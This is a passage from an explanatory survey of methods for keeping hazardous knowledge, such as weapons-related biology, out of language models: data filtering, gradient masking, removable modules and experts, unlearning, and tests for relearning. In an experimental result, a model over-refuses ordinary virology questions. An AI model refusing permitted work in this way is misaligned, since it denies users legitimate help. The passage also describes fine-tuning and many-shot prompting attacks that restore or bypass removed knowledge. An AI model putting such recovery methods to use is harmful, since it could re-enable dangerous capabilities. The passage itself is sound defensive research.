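- Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder and likewise does not train the model to predict it. The text becomes less coherent, but the model never sees the word.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and reported the main result as a "compute slowdown". To calculate it, they take a filtered model and measure its loss on medical text, meaning how badly it predicts that text. They then estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

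$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

where both models have equal loss on medical text. For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, an unfiltered one would need a single hour to become equally bad at medicine.

This doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less, or that someone would need 7,000 times the compute to teach it medicine afterwards. The exact number is also uncertain. The models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, while a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so the estimate appears to rely on extending the unfiltered curve well below the smallest model. This probably doesn't change which method is better, because the gap between them is so large.

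Loss could also overstate how well token filtering works, because loss masking interferes directly with how a model learns to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in the humanities or in science outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. It made answers to open-ended health questions less correct by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures).

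The wrong answers were often fluent. A model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults. An overseer should not expect a filtered model to indicate when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The developer also has to train the model to decline questions in subjects where users might act on the answers.

With both methods, filtering worked better in larger models. An unfiltered model learns more medicine as it grows, while a filtered one has little medical text to learn from, so the gap widens. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from scaling up as the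 unfiltered ones, but on other proteins they gained about as much.

That average combines very different results for different virus families. In the largest protein model, most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. An overseer who worried mainly about influenza could look at the average and wrongly conclude that the filter had worked. The comparison with an unfiltered model therefore needs separate results for each part of the forget domain.

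It is unclear whether the trend continues in the largest models. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and ask for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of bad labels by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random. They found that when a classifier is fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors makes the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold. This removes nearly all of the forget domain and a good part of everything else, but a large enough model can still learn its other subjects from the remaining text, though it performs somewhat worse on all of them.

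Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective, so a developer can't save money by filtering only the last part of the training data. This result also makes it more practical to create a trusted copy with the missing subject added back, because the developer would not have to restart training.

### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

An old objection to filtering is that a model has to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it. A model that has never read about nerve agents might not notice that a question is about one.

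*Deep Ignorance* reports that two teams filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of their pretraining data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of these filtered models themselves. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks and much more vulnerable to prompts that contain several examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

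*Mark, Don't Erase* also tests how precisely models refuse. A model that had learned only to refuse hazardous questions also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while one that had learned the hazardous answers as well, behind its special marker, refused 33. The experimenters then varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that knew more of the hazardous material were better at refusing it without also refusing harmless questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs). This comparison shows that knowledge helps with precise refusal, but it included no model trained on filtered data, so it doesn't show that a filtered model can't refuse.

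Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

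Their explanation is that a filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than recognising toxic text, where a model must judge whether a familiar word appears in a harmful setting. However, the filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out all of virology therefore can't rely on refusal training to make the model refuse questions about enhancing a virus while still answering questions about treating it.

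To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a small set of documents. They suggest it doesn't work for propensities, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, because a model can pick those up without any particular document. This fits the evidence so far, but the tests on toxic text used small models, and nobody seems to have filtered both kinds of material from the training data of the same large model and compared the effects.

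The objection is strongest when a model has to refuse selectively. A model can probably learn to avoid a whole subject without knowing it, but one that should discuss most of a subject and refuse a small part probably needs to know both parts.

### Suitable targets and what developers disclose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better for broad domains than for narrow behaviours. One likely reason is that a broad domain such as medicine has its own vocabulary, which makes it easier for a classifier to find. A narrow behaviour such as flattery has no distinctive vocabulary and could appear in a novel, a business email or a film review.

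Weapons-related biology falls in between because it is a body of knowledge, but a narrow one that shares most of its vocabulary with harmless research. The keyword list removed more than four times as many annealing documents as the classifier would have with a threshold of 0.5. The narrower the target, the more harmless related material a filter removes for the same recall, unless the developer uses a better classifier or filters by token.

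Developers have said little about how they make these choices. When *Deep Ignorance* was published in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to the paper, none had given precise details of what content they filtered, how much of it there was, how they filtered it, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, a developer's statement that it filters its training data could mean anything from blocking a short list of websites to using a classifier with a threshold of 0.01.

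In 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues called it widely used in production models. Both claims rely on company documents from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence that filtering is common than they are of how developers filter their newest models.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they filter out. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins, and its developers reported that the model became substantially worse at predicting mutations in them. Disclosure at this level lets outsiders test whether a filter worked, but attackers can also learn from it which data to put back. Other researchers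 have fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes its developers had excluded, and improved some of its dual-use abilities.

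## Separating or removing knowledge inside a model

Filtering training data removes the same knowledge for every user. A vaccine laboratory that needs virology gets the same model as a school that doesn't. The developer could train a second model with the virology papers left in, but each further combination of subjects would need another pretraining run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call such a combination a capability profile and consider a separate run for each profile prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

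Training one model to refuse certain users is much cheaper, but the knowledge stays in the weights, where a determined user may be able to extract it. The two remaining options are to control where the network stores a subject during training and later switch that part off, or to train on everything and try to remove the subject afterwards. Separation during training has worked considerably better so far, although the tests used models far smaller than the leading ones.

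### Gradient routing

In an ordinary training step, the training program measures the model's loss on some text, then works backwards through the network to calculate a gradient for every weight. The gradient shows how the loss would change if that weight changed. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training on a virology paper can change any weight in the model, so knowledge of virology ends up mixed with everything else the model learns.

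Gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced, restricts which part of the network learns from which data. The developer labels the training data, reserves part of the network for the labelled subject, and multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the label. In its simplest form, the update for weight $w_i$ on training example $z$ is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(z)\, g_i$$

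where $g_i$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each step) and $m_i(z)$ is the mask, usually 0 or 1.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the developer reserves the second for virology. A virology paper produces gradients of 0.4 and 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. Without a mask, the weights would fall by 0.04 and 0.06. With a mask that multiplies the first gradient by 0 and the second by 1, the first weight stays the same and the second still falls by 0.06. The model uses both weights to process the paper, and the mask affects only how they are updated. After training, the developer sets the second weight to zero, a step called ablation, which removes the virology knowledge stored in it.

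The original version of gradient routing masked the signals that pass backwards between parts of the network. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of its developers acknowledged that this version hurt performance a lot in a small model trained on children's stories. The developer expected much better results from masking each weight's own gradient, as in the example above.

### Selective gradient masking

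Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues built that improved version, selective gradient masking, for *Beyond Data Filtering*. In each layer of their larger model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. They then treated three groups of training text differently:

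| Training text | While the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as forget domain | The whole network is active | The reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as retain domain | The reserved weights are set to zero | All the other weights |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | The whole network is active | All weights |

During training on retain-domain text, the model learns to work without the reserved weights, so removing them at the end does less damage.

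Selective gradient masking is attractive mainly because it copes better than filtering with labelling mistakes. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. With masking, a missed document can update every weight, but most of its effect is still on the reserved ones. Those weights already specialise in the subject, so similar text produces stronger gradients in them even without a mask. Researchers call this absorption, and Shilov and colleagues confirmed it by measuring the gradients.

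They also measured how much knowledge escapes. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After ablation, the model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

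A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But Spanish is an easier case than weapons-related virology, because many Spanish words never appear in the text the model should learn from.

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model trained with gradient masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It seems to have learned some medicine and chemistry from the articles on those subjects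 without picking up as much of the biology in them.

The method slowed the learning of everything else. Shilov and colleagues put the loss of general knowledge, compared with a model trained normally on all the data, at the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the training compute (they give both figures). The filtered models did better than the normal model on general knowledge because they spent the same compute on fewer subjects. A developer with accurate labels and no need for a version of the model that knows biology would therefore do better to filter the data.

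The removal also held up under fine-tuning. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to match the normal model's performance on biology, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million with the weak one. After RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, it took 13 million. These models were too small to test for dangerous knowledge, so all of these comparisons are based on how well the models predict text.

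### Switching modules on and off

Selective gradient masking produces two versions of a model, one with the reserved weights and one without. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer keeps a large core MLP and gains a small auxiliary MLP for each specialist subject. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

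where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the auxiliary modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. To serve a bank, the operator might turn on only the cybersecurity module. For a vaccine laboratory, it would turn on virology instead.

During training, a batch of virology text activates the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. Letting the core learn from virology text more often makes the model better at virology but makes that knowledge harder to separate from the rest. On general text, the program sometimes also activates a random auxiliary module, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

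Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They take a model's loss on a subject, find the step at which an ordinary model trained on all the data had the same loss, and divide by the ordinary model's full number of steps:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{step at which the ordinary model had the same loss}}{\text{ordinary model's total steps}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one, and a lower ratio is better for a subject it should have no knowledge of.

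The first GRAM experiment used two million synthetic children's stories in 48 categories, four of which had their own modules. With the *Alien Encounters* module on, the ratio for those stories was 0.99. With the *A Deadline or Time Limit* module off, the ratio for deadline stories was 0.61. A ratio of 0.61 means that if the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, the GRAM model predicted deadline stories only as well as the ordinary model had at step 6,100.

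GRAM's ratio of 0.61 is slightly below the 0.65 scored by a model trained with the deadline stories filtered out. The filtered model's score is a fairer target than zero, because most of what it takes to predict a children's story is the same whatever the story is about, and a model can learn that from the other categories. General performance suffered slightly, with a core ratio of 0.94 compared with 0.96 for filtering.

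In the second experiment, which was closer to real use, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It also needed only a fifth as much training, because one run produced all five profiles they compared (the core alone, or the core with one of the four modules), while filtering needed a separate run for each.

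That saving depends on how many profiles a developer wants. A developer who wants only one restricted model saves nothing, but four modules allow 16 combinations in principle. The model was no worse at virology with all four modules on than with only the virology module on.

A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM in most of these tests and took as little compute. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, then added a detachable LoRA module for each subject. They warn, though, that small specialist datasets favour LoRA. LoRA did worse when they turned on several modules at once. It also did much worse when only half of the data had labels. GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering, presumably because of absorption. Real corpora normally have incomplete labels, so this may be the best reason to choose GRAM.

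The third experiment repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, models that kept virology but had the other subjects removed stayed close to the ordinary model on virology and fell further behind it on the removed subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, except for an unusually high virology score at 5 billion weights, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their training settings. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

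It is much less clear how well the removal would survive a serious attack. Roland and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each removed subject. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. But the attacks on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used up to 300 million tokens, 600 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly recover the knowledge, even in filtered models.

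The researchers also don't know how training a GRAM model to follow instructions would affect it. That step, which every commercial chatbot goes through, could weaken or strengthen the separation. The developer also has to keep the full set of weights secret, since anyone who steals them can turn every module on.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and selective gradient masking both require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called REX for existing models. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, one of the models used in the paper, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time.

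REX first finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies eight of these in each layer and weakens the originals. It then continues training, with hazardous text updating only the copies and general text updating only the original experts. Extra terms in the training loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. Because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous text, their hazardous knowledge fades. Finally, the developer removes the copies and runs a short round of RMU on the remaining model.

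Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, the test of weapons-related biology. The finished REX model scored 80.8% with the extra experts and 32.4% without them, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The two versions share every other weight, so the extra experts must account for the difference. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the same number of experts at random hardly changed the score.

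However, removing the experts caused only part of the drop in score. Without the round of RMU, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9%, and RMU without relocation lowered the original model's score to 41.6%. The complete procedure also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The order of the steps made a large difference:

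| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone, tuned as a separate baseline | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning and then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which is the right figure for a developer who finishes all of its own training before release. The extra experts, while attached, absorb most of the hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return, and removing them removes that knowledge. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% is a better guide to what they would get from harmless fine-tuning. A deliberate attack with biology papers could well recover more. In both cases, REX is still a clear improvement on RMU alone.

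### Unlearning

Sometimes nobody knows what to withhold from a model until training is over. A hospital might discover that a finished model can recite a patient's address. Retraining the model without that record would solve the problem but would be expensive. Unlearning is an attempt to get a similar result by changing the existing weights.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for removing knowledge from a model, none of which requires the knowledge to leave the weights. The model should stop giving the unwanted answers, including when someone rephrases the question. Its other answers should stay about the same, and the process should take less compute than retraining.

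Most methods train the model on two goals at once, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, summarise as

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{suppress}}(\theta; D_{\text{forget}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

The first term penalises the model for any knowledge of the forget domain it still shows, the second penalises it for changing on the retain domain, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

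The simplest version, gradient ascent, has only the first term. It reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget text, but nothing stops the model from getting worse at everything else too. When Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5, WMDP-Bio fell to 25.0%, but MMLU also fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, barely better than guessing.

RMU is a more careful method. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text to be forgotten produces activity in a fixed random direction, which is useless to later layers. The training also keeps the layer's activity on text to be retained close to what it was. RMU left Qwen3.5's MMLU score at 82.4% while cutting its WMDP-Bio score by almost half.

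The table above shows that little of that cut survived. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so the model can hardly have relearned the biology from it. Most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that models learn to suppress the target knowledge instead of erasing it. Blocking an answer is often an easier way to satisfy the training goal than dismantling whatever produces it, but the block can be lost in later training that does not reward keeping it.

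Newer methods improve the initial result more than its durability. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and retention of 0.970 in one test, compared with 0.828 for the next best method, but both did worse after the experimenters fine-tuned the models on the forget set. Such tests are hard to interpret alone, because any model will learn facts it is trained on. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a better comparison, with a model retrained without the facts. Models treated with older methods, including gradient ascent, recovered the facts quickly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still fell short of retraining.

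### Checking whether unlearning changes the right weights

If unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge, it should change different weights from those that hold the knowledge. This is difficult to check in an ordinary model because no one knows which weights hold which knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues built the LACUNA testbed to avoid this problem by choosing in advance which weights will hold the knowledge.

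They took existing models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and continued training them on text about 1,200 fictional people, including their email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They used the same kind of gradient masking as above, so text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

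LACUNA scores how precisely an unlearning method targets the weights that hold the forget set. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from this group shows stronger signs of editing than a randomly chosen weight from the rest of the model. A method that edits indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one scores 1. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three current methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. SimNPO had nearly matched the best result on the usual tests of the model's answers, so those tests did not reveal that it was editing almost at random.

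Boglioni and colleagues also ran a simple unlearning method that they allowed to edit only the correct weights, and it scored 0.915. They then fine-tuned all the models on data about other fictional people and checked whether the forgotten email addresses came back in 200 attempts. The targeted method leaked the least. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, it was no more resistant than SimNPO, so precise editing doesn't fully explain resistance to leaking.

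The targeted method also depended on information that a developer wouldn't have. In a normally trained model, a fact may be spread so widely that there is no small set of weights to edit. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights or modules during training where possible. This is a good argument for separation, but it doesn't help the hospital whose model is already trained.

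### Making a model resist future learning

Once a developer releases a model's weights, someone else can train the model to add knowledge it lacks. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tried to prepare a model so that later training on a forbidden subject would work poorly.

Their method, gradient sealing, exploits the gates in a model's MLP layers. Each gate multiplies its input $h$ by some weights to get a number $u$, then passes $u$ through a curve $\phi$. The gradient for those weights is

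$$c\,\phi'(u)\,h$$

where $\phi'(u)$ is the slope of the curve and $c$ depends on the rest of the network. At $u = 0$ the slope is 0.5. At $u = -10$ its size is about 0.0004, over a thousand times smaller, so training barely changes the gate's weights.

The developer first briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text about the forbidden subject, and notes which gates this training pushes upwards. The developer then trains the original model to keep $u$ very negative at those gates when reading forbidden text, to suppress forbidden answers, and to preserve normal ones.

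An early experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this is difficult because training can use other parts of the model. They completely blocked learning in the 10% of MLP channels that seemed most important for the forbidden subject, and the model still learned about three quarters as much as before. The gates meant to restrict learning were also far from fully closed. In the model they examined, the average slope at the selected gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text, and by 11% on text the model was supposed to handle normally.

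The main tests used questions about 20 invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned each model on questions the developer hadn't seen. Li and colleagues then measured how much of the answers the model could reproduce, counting only attacks that left it at least 90% as useful as before. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, sealing lowered the highest score from 50.1% to 27.9%, slightly better than the best rival method, which lowered it to 30.5%. Sealing made no practical difference to the largest model tested, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights, whose highest score was 98.5% without any defence and 98.4% with sealing.

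On WMDP-Bio, a test of weapons-related biology, a sealed model scored 34.1% after an attack, compared with 65.4% for the undefended one. But a model defended with RMU scored 34.8%, and every other defence kept the score below 40%. The attack used only 150 updates on 16 examples each, which was probably too short to tell good defences from bad ones. Sealing is an interesting idea, but developers shouldn't rely on it yet when releasing weights.

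### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on when the developer identifies the knowledge, how good the labels are, and who will hold the weights.

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No user of the model needs the knowledge, training hasn't started, and the labels are good | Filter | The model learns from whatever the filter misses, and a version with the knowledge needs more training |
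| Different users need different subjects, or many documents have no label | Separate during pretraining, with GRAM or selective gradient masking | Tests stop at 5 billion weights, and the developer must guard the full version |
| A mixture-of-experts model already exists, and the developer wants a full version and a public one | Move the knowledge into removable experts | Harmless fine-tuning of the public version brings back a good part of it |
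| A problem appears after training, and the developer keeps control of the weights | Unlearn, then test again after every later update | The knowledge is probably still there, and further training may restore it |
| The developer will publish the weights, and deliberate misuse would be very harmful | Filter or separate before release, and don't rely on unlearning or sealing | An attacker with enough suitable text can still teach the model the subject |

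## Testing whether the knowledge is really absent

After filtering, separating or unlearning a subject, a developer normally tests the model on it. A score near random guessing is only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent. The model may still have the knowledge without showing it. In Qwen3.5, for example, fine-tuning on unrelated text restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed. The model may also be able to infer a missing fact from hints that the filter left in the training data. Or it may lack the knowledge but need very little text to learn it.

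In a small experiment reported in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model on molecules written as strings of text, but withheld the training signal for the digit that closes a ring of atoms. The model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the signal, the probability was 0.36. A test beforehand would have correctly rated the model as ignorant of ring closure, but would not have shown that the model could learn it almost immediately.

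An overseer can learn more from four tests, run from least to most resource-intensive: closed-book questions, open-book questions, limited fine-tuning, and measuring how much data or compute the model needs to regain the knowledge. Each test requires a comparison with another model.

### Closed-book questions

In a closed-book test, the model answers from its weights alone, without documents or web search. A model that knows nothing about a subject can score higher than random guessing, the obvious baseline. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text. They prepared several versions of this text, some without material about 500 chosen facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They tested the models in Persian with five possible answers per question, so random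 guessing would score 20%.

| Persian training text | Score with similar wrong answers | Score with random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (English model only) | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Random sentences removed, facts kept | 47.2% | 61.4% |

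The English model had never trained on Persian, yet it scored 26%, or 31% when the wrong answers were easy to rule out. An overseer who expected 20% from a model without the relevant knowledge would have wrongly concluded that this one had it. A Persian name is a good clue that someone was born in Iran, so a useful question offers several Iranian cities as possible answers.

The last row of the table is a control. Removing a similar amount of text at random hardly changed the score, so the lower scores in the two rows above it come from the missing facts, not from having less Persian text. Removing only the sentences that named both subject and answer lowered the score on the harder test by less than seven points. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the connection from neighbouring sentences. Removing every mention of the subject worked much better, although the model could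 still carry some facts over from English.

### Facts the model can infer

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave enough evidence to infer it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) started the work on this problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between familiar cities and an unnamed "City 50337", for example that it is 16,900 km from Sydney. Every familiar city was at least 2,000 km away, and no training example identified the unnamed city. Afterwards the model could often identify the city as Paris, place it in France and pick a food that people eat there. It had none of the distances in its context and wrote out no reasoning.

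GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, so the ability may grow with scale. But it was unreliable. On another task, the models had to work out mathematical functions from examples of inputs and outputs, and they failed completely on some functions. The city task also gave the models about 5,000 measurements for each hidden city, all in much the same form, whereas hints about a rare laboratory method would be fewer and harder to combine.

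*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) applies the term "out-of-context reasoning" to any conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies one form of this, in which models use facts from earlier training to draw inferences about later training examples. The paper also describes work in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable during training than from unreliable ones.

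Evidence on whether models can combine two separate facts is mixed. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts, but when asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately. They usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps first. They could also answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one was a real fact from pretraining.

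That last exception seems to matter a lot in practice. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions that combine real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions that combine two facts and 34% of those that combine three. Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The failures with invented facts are therefore not a reliable general limit on what models can infer.

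A closed-book test should let the model reason in writing, since a user would, and should include questions that require it to combine facts. To distinguish inference from memory, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). An overseer can check for such questions by searching the filtered corpus. If the subject and answer never appear together there and the model still answers correctly, better filtering of direct statements probably won't help.

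### Open-book questions and limited fine-tuning

In an open-book test, the overseer asks the same questions but puts a document with the answer in the model's context. If the model still fails, its low closed-book score is poor evidence of missing knowledge, because the model may be refusing to answer or misreading the questions. If it succeeds, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did, missing knowledge is a more likely explanation for the low closed-book score. The overseer also learns that the model could use those facts if it found them through a web search.

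The next test is limited fine-tuning, starting with harmless text. A large rebound in the score suggests that the knowledge was only suppressed, but general skills can also cause one. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Agreement between its predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 would be perfect. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, even though the filtered model had never trained on viral proteins or their close relatives. After the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered model was still 0.091 ahead.

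The overseer therefore needs to apply the same harmless fine-tuning to a model that never had the knowledge. If the model being tested is very large, this second model may have to be smaller, which makes the comparison less exact.

The overseer then fine-tunes the model on a small amount of text from the forget domain. The test afterwards should cover facts that this text doesn't contain, because any model will improve on facts it was just trained on. If training on half of the facts also restores the other half, the model probably contained them already.

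### Relearning cost

Limited fine-tuning shows whether a particular amount of training brings the knowledge back. To judge whether that amount is large or small, the overseer can compare it with training a new model:

$$\text{relative relearning cost} = \frac{\text{tokens the tested model needs to reach a set level}}{\text{tokens a same-size model needs from scratch}}$$

A result of 1 means that the tested model's earlier training didn't help it at all. Marosi and Antal applied this measure to models of chess, the board game Othello, molecular strings and web text. In the main chess experiment, they removed the training signal for moves made when the player's king was in check, which was the case in about 7% of positions. Those moves stayed in the models' input, as with the loss masking that Rathi and Radford used for medicine. Later they restored the signal and trained each model until it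 put 60% of its probability on legal moves in those positions.

From their most advanced checkpoints, the models needed 0.10–0.78% of the tokens required from scratch. This excludes 50 preparatory steps that restore the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past gradients. Those steps contained none of the withheld moves, but counting them raises the range to 3.1–7.5%. The higher range is probably more relevant to someone who downloads only a model's weights, since they would have to rebuild those averages.

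The skill came back quickly because the models had learned much of it from the rest of the game. In positions with at least two legal replies to check, the legal reply that one model rated most likely matched the human player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. Its main weakness was putting about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Models trained only on games without any checks ranked the legal replies almost as well. A document filter that catches every example of a skill can therefore still let a model learn most of that skill from other documents.

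A trained model may learn any new rule faster than an untrained one. To test this, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way. Models trained from scratch needed nearly the same number of tokens to learn the real and scrambled rules, within a factor of 1.06. Models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. At least part of the saving on the real rule therefore came from the models' existing knowledge of chess rather than a general ability to learn new rules.

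Marosi and Antal found similar patterns in Othello and in web text. In Othello, a player with no legal move has to pass, and models that had never been given the signal for passing learned it within about eight training steps. For web text, they withheld the names of capital cities from two models with 7 billion weights. Starting from the final checkpoint, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% as many tokens to reach the set level as they would have needed from scratch. From the checkpoint before it, they needed 11% and 12%. From the earliest three checkpoints, they didn't reach that level before the experiment ended.

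A filter removed 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language, from the training text of another model with 7 billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When it continued training on unfiltered text, it closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After extra training equal to 13% of its original training, 37% of its Rust programs compiled, up from 18% and close to the unfiltered model's 41%.

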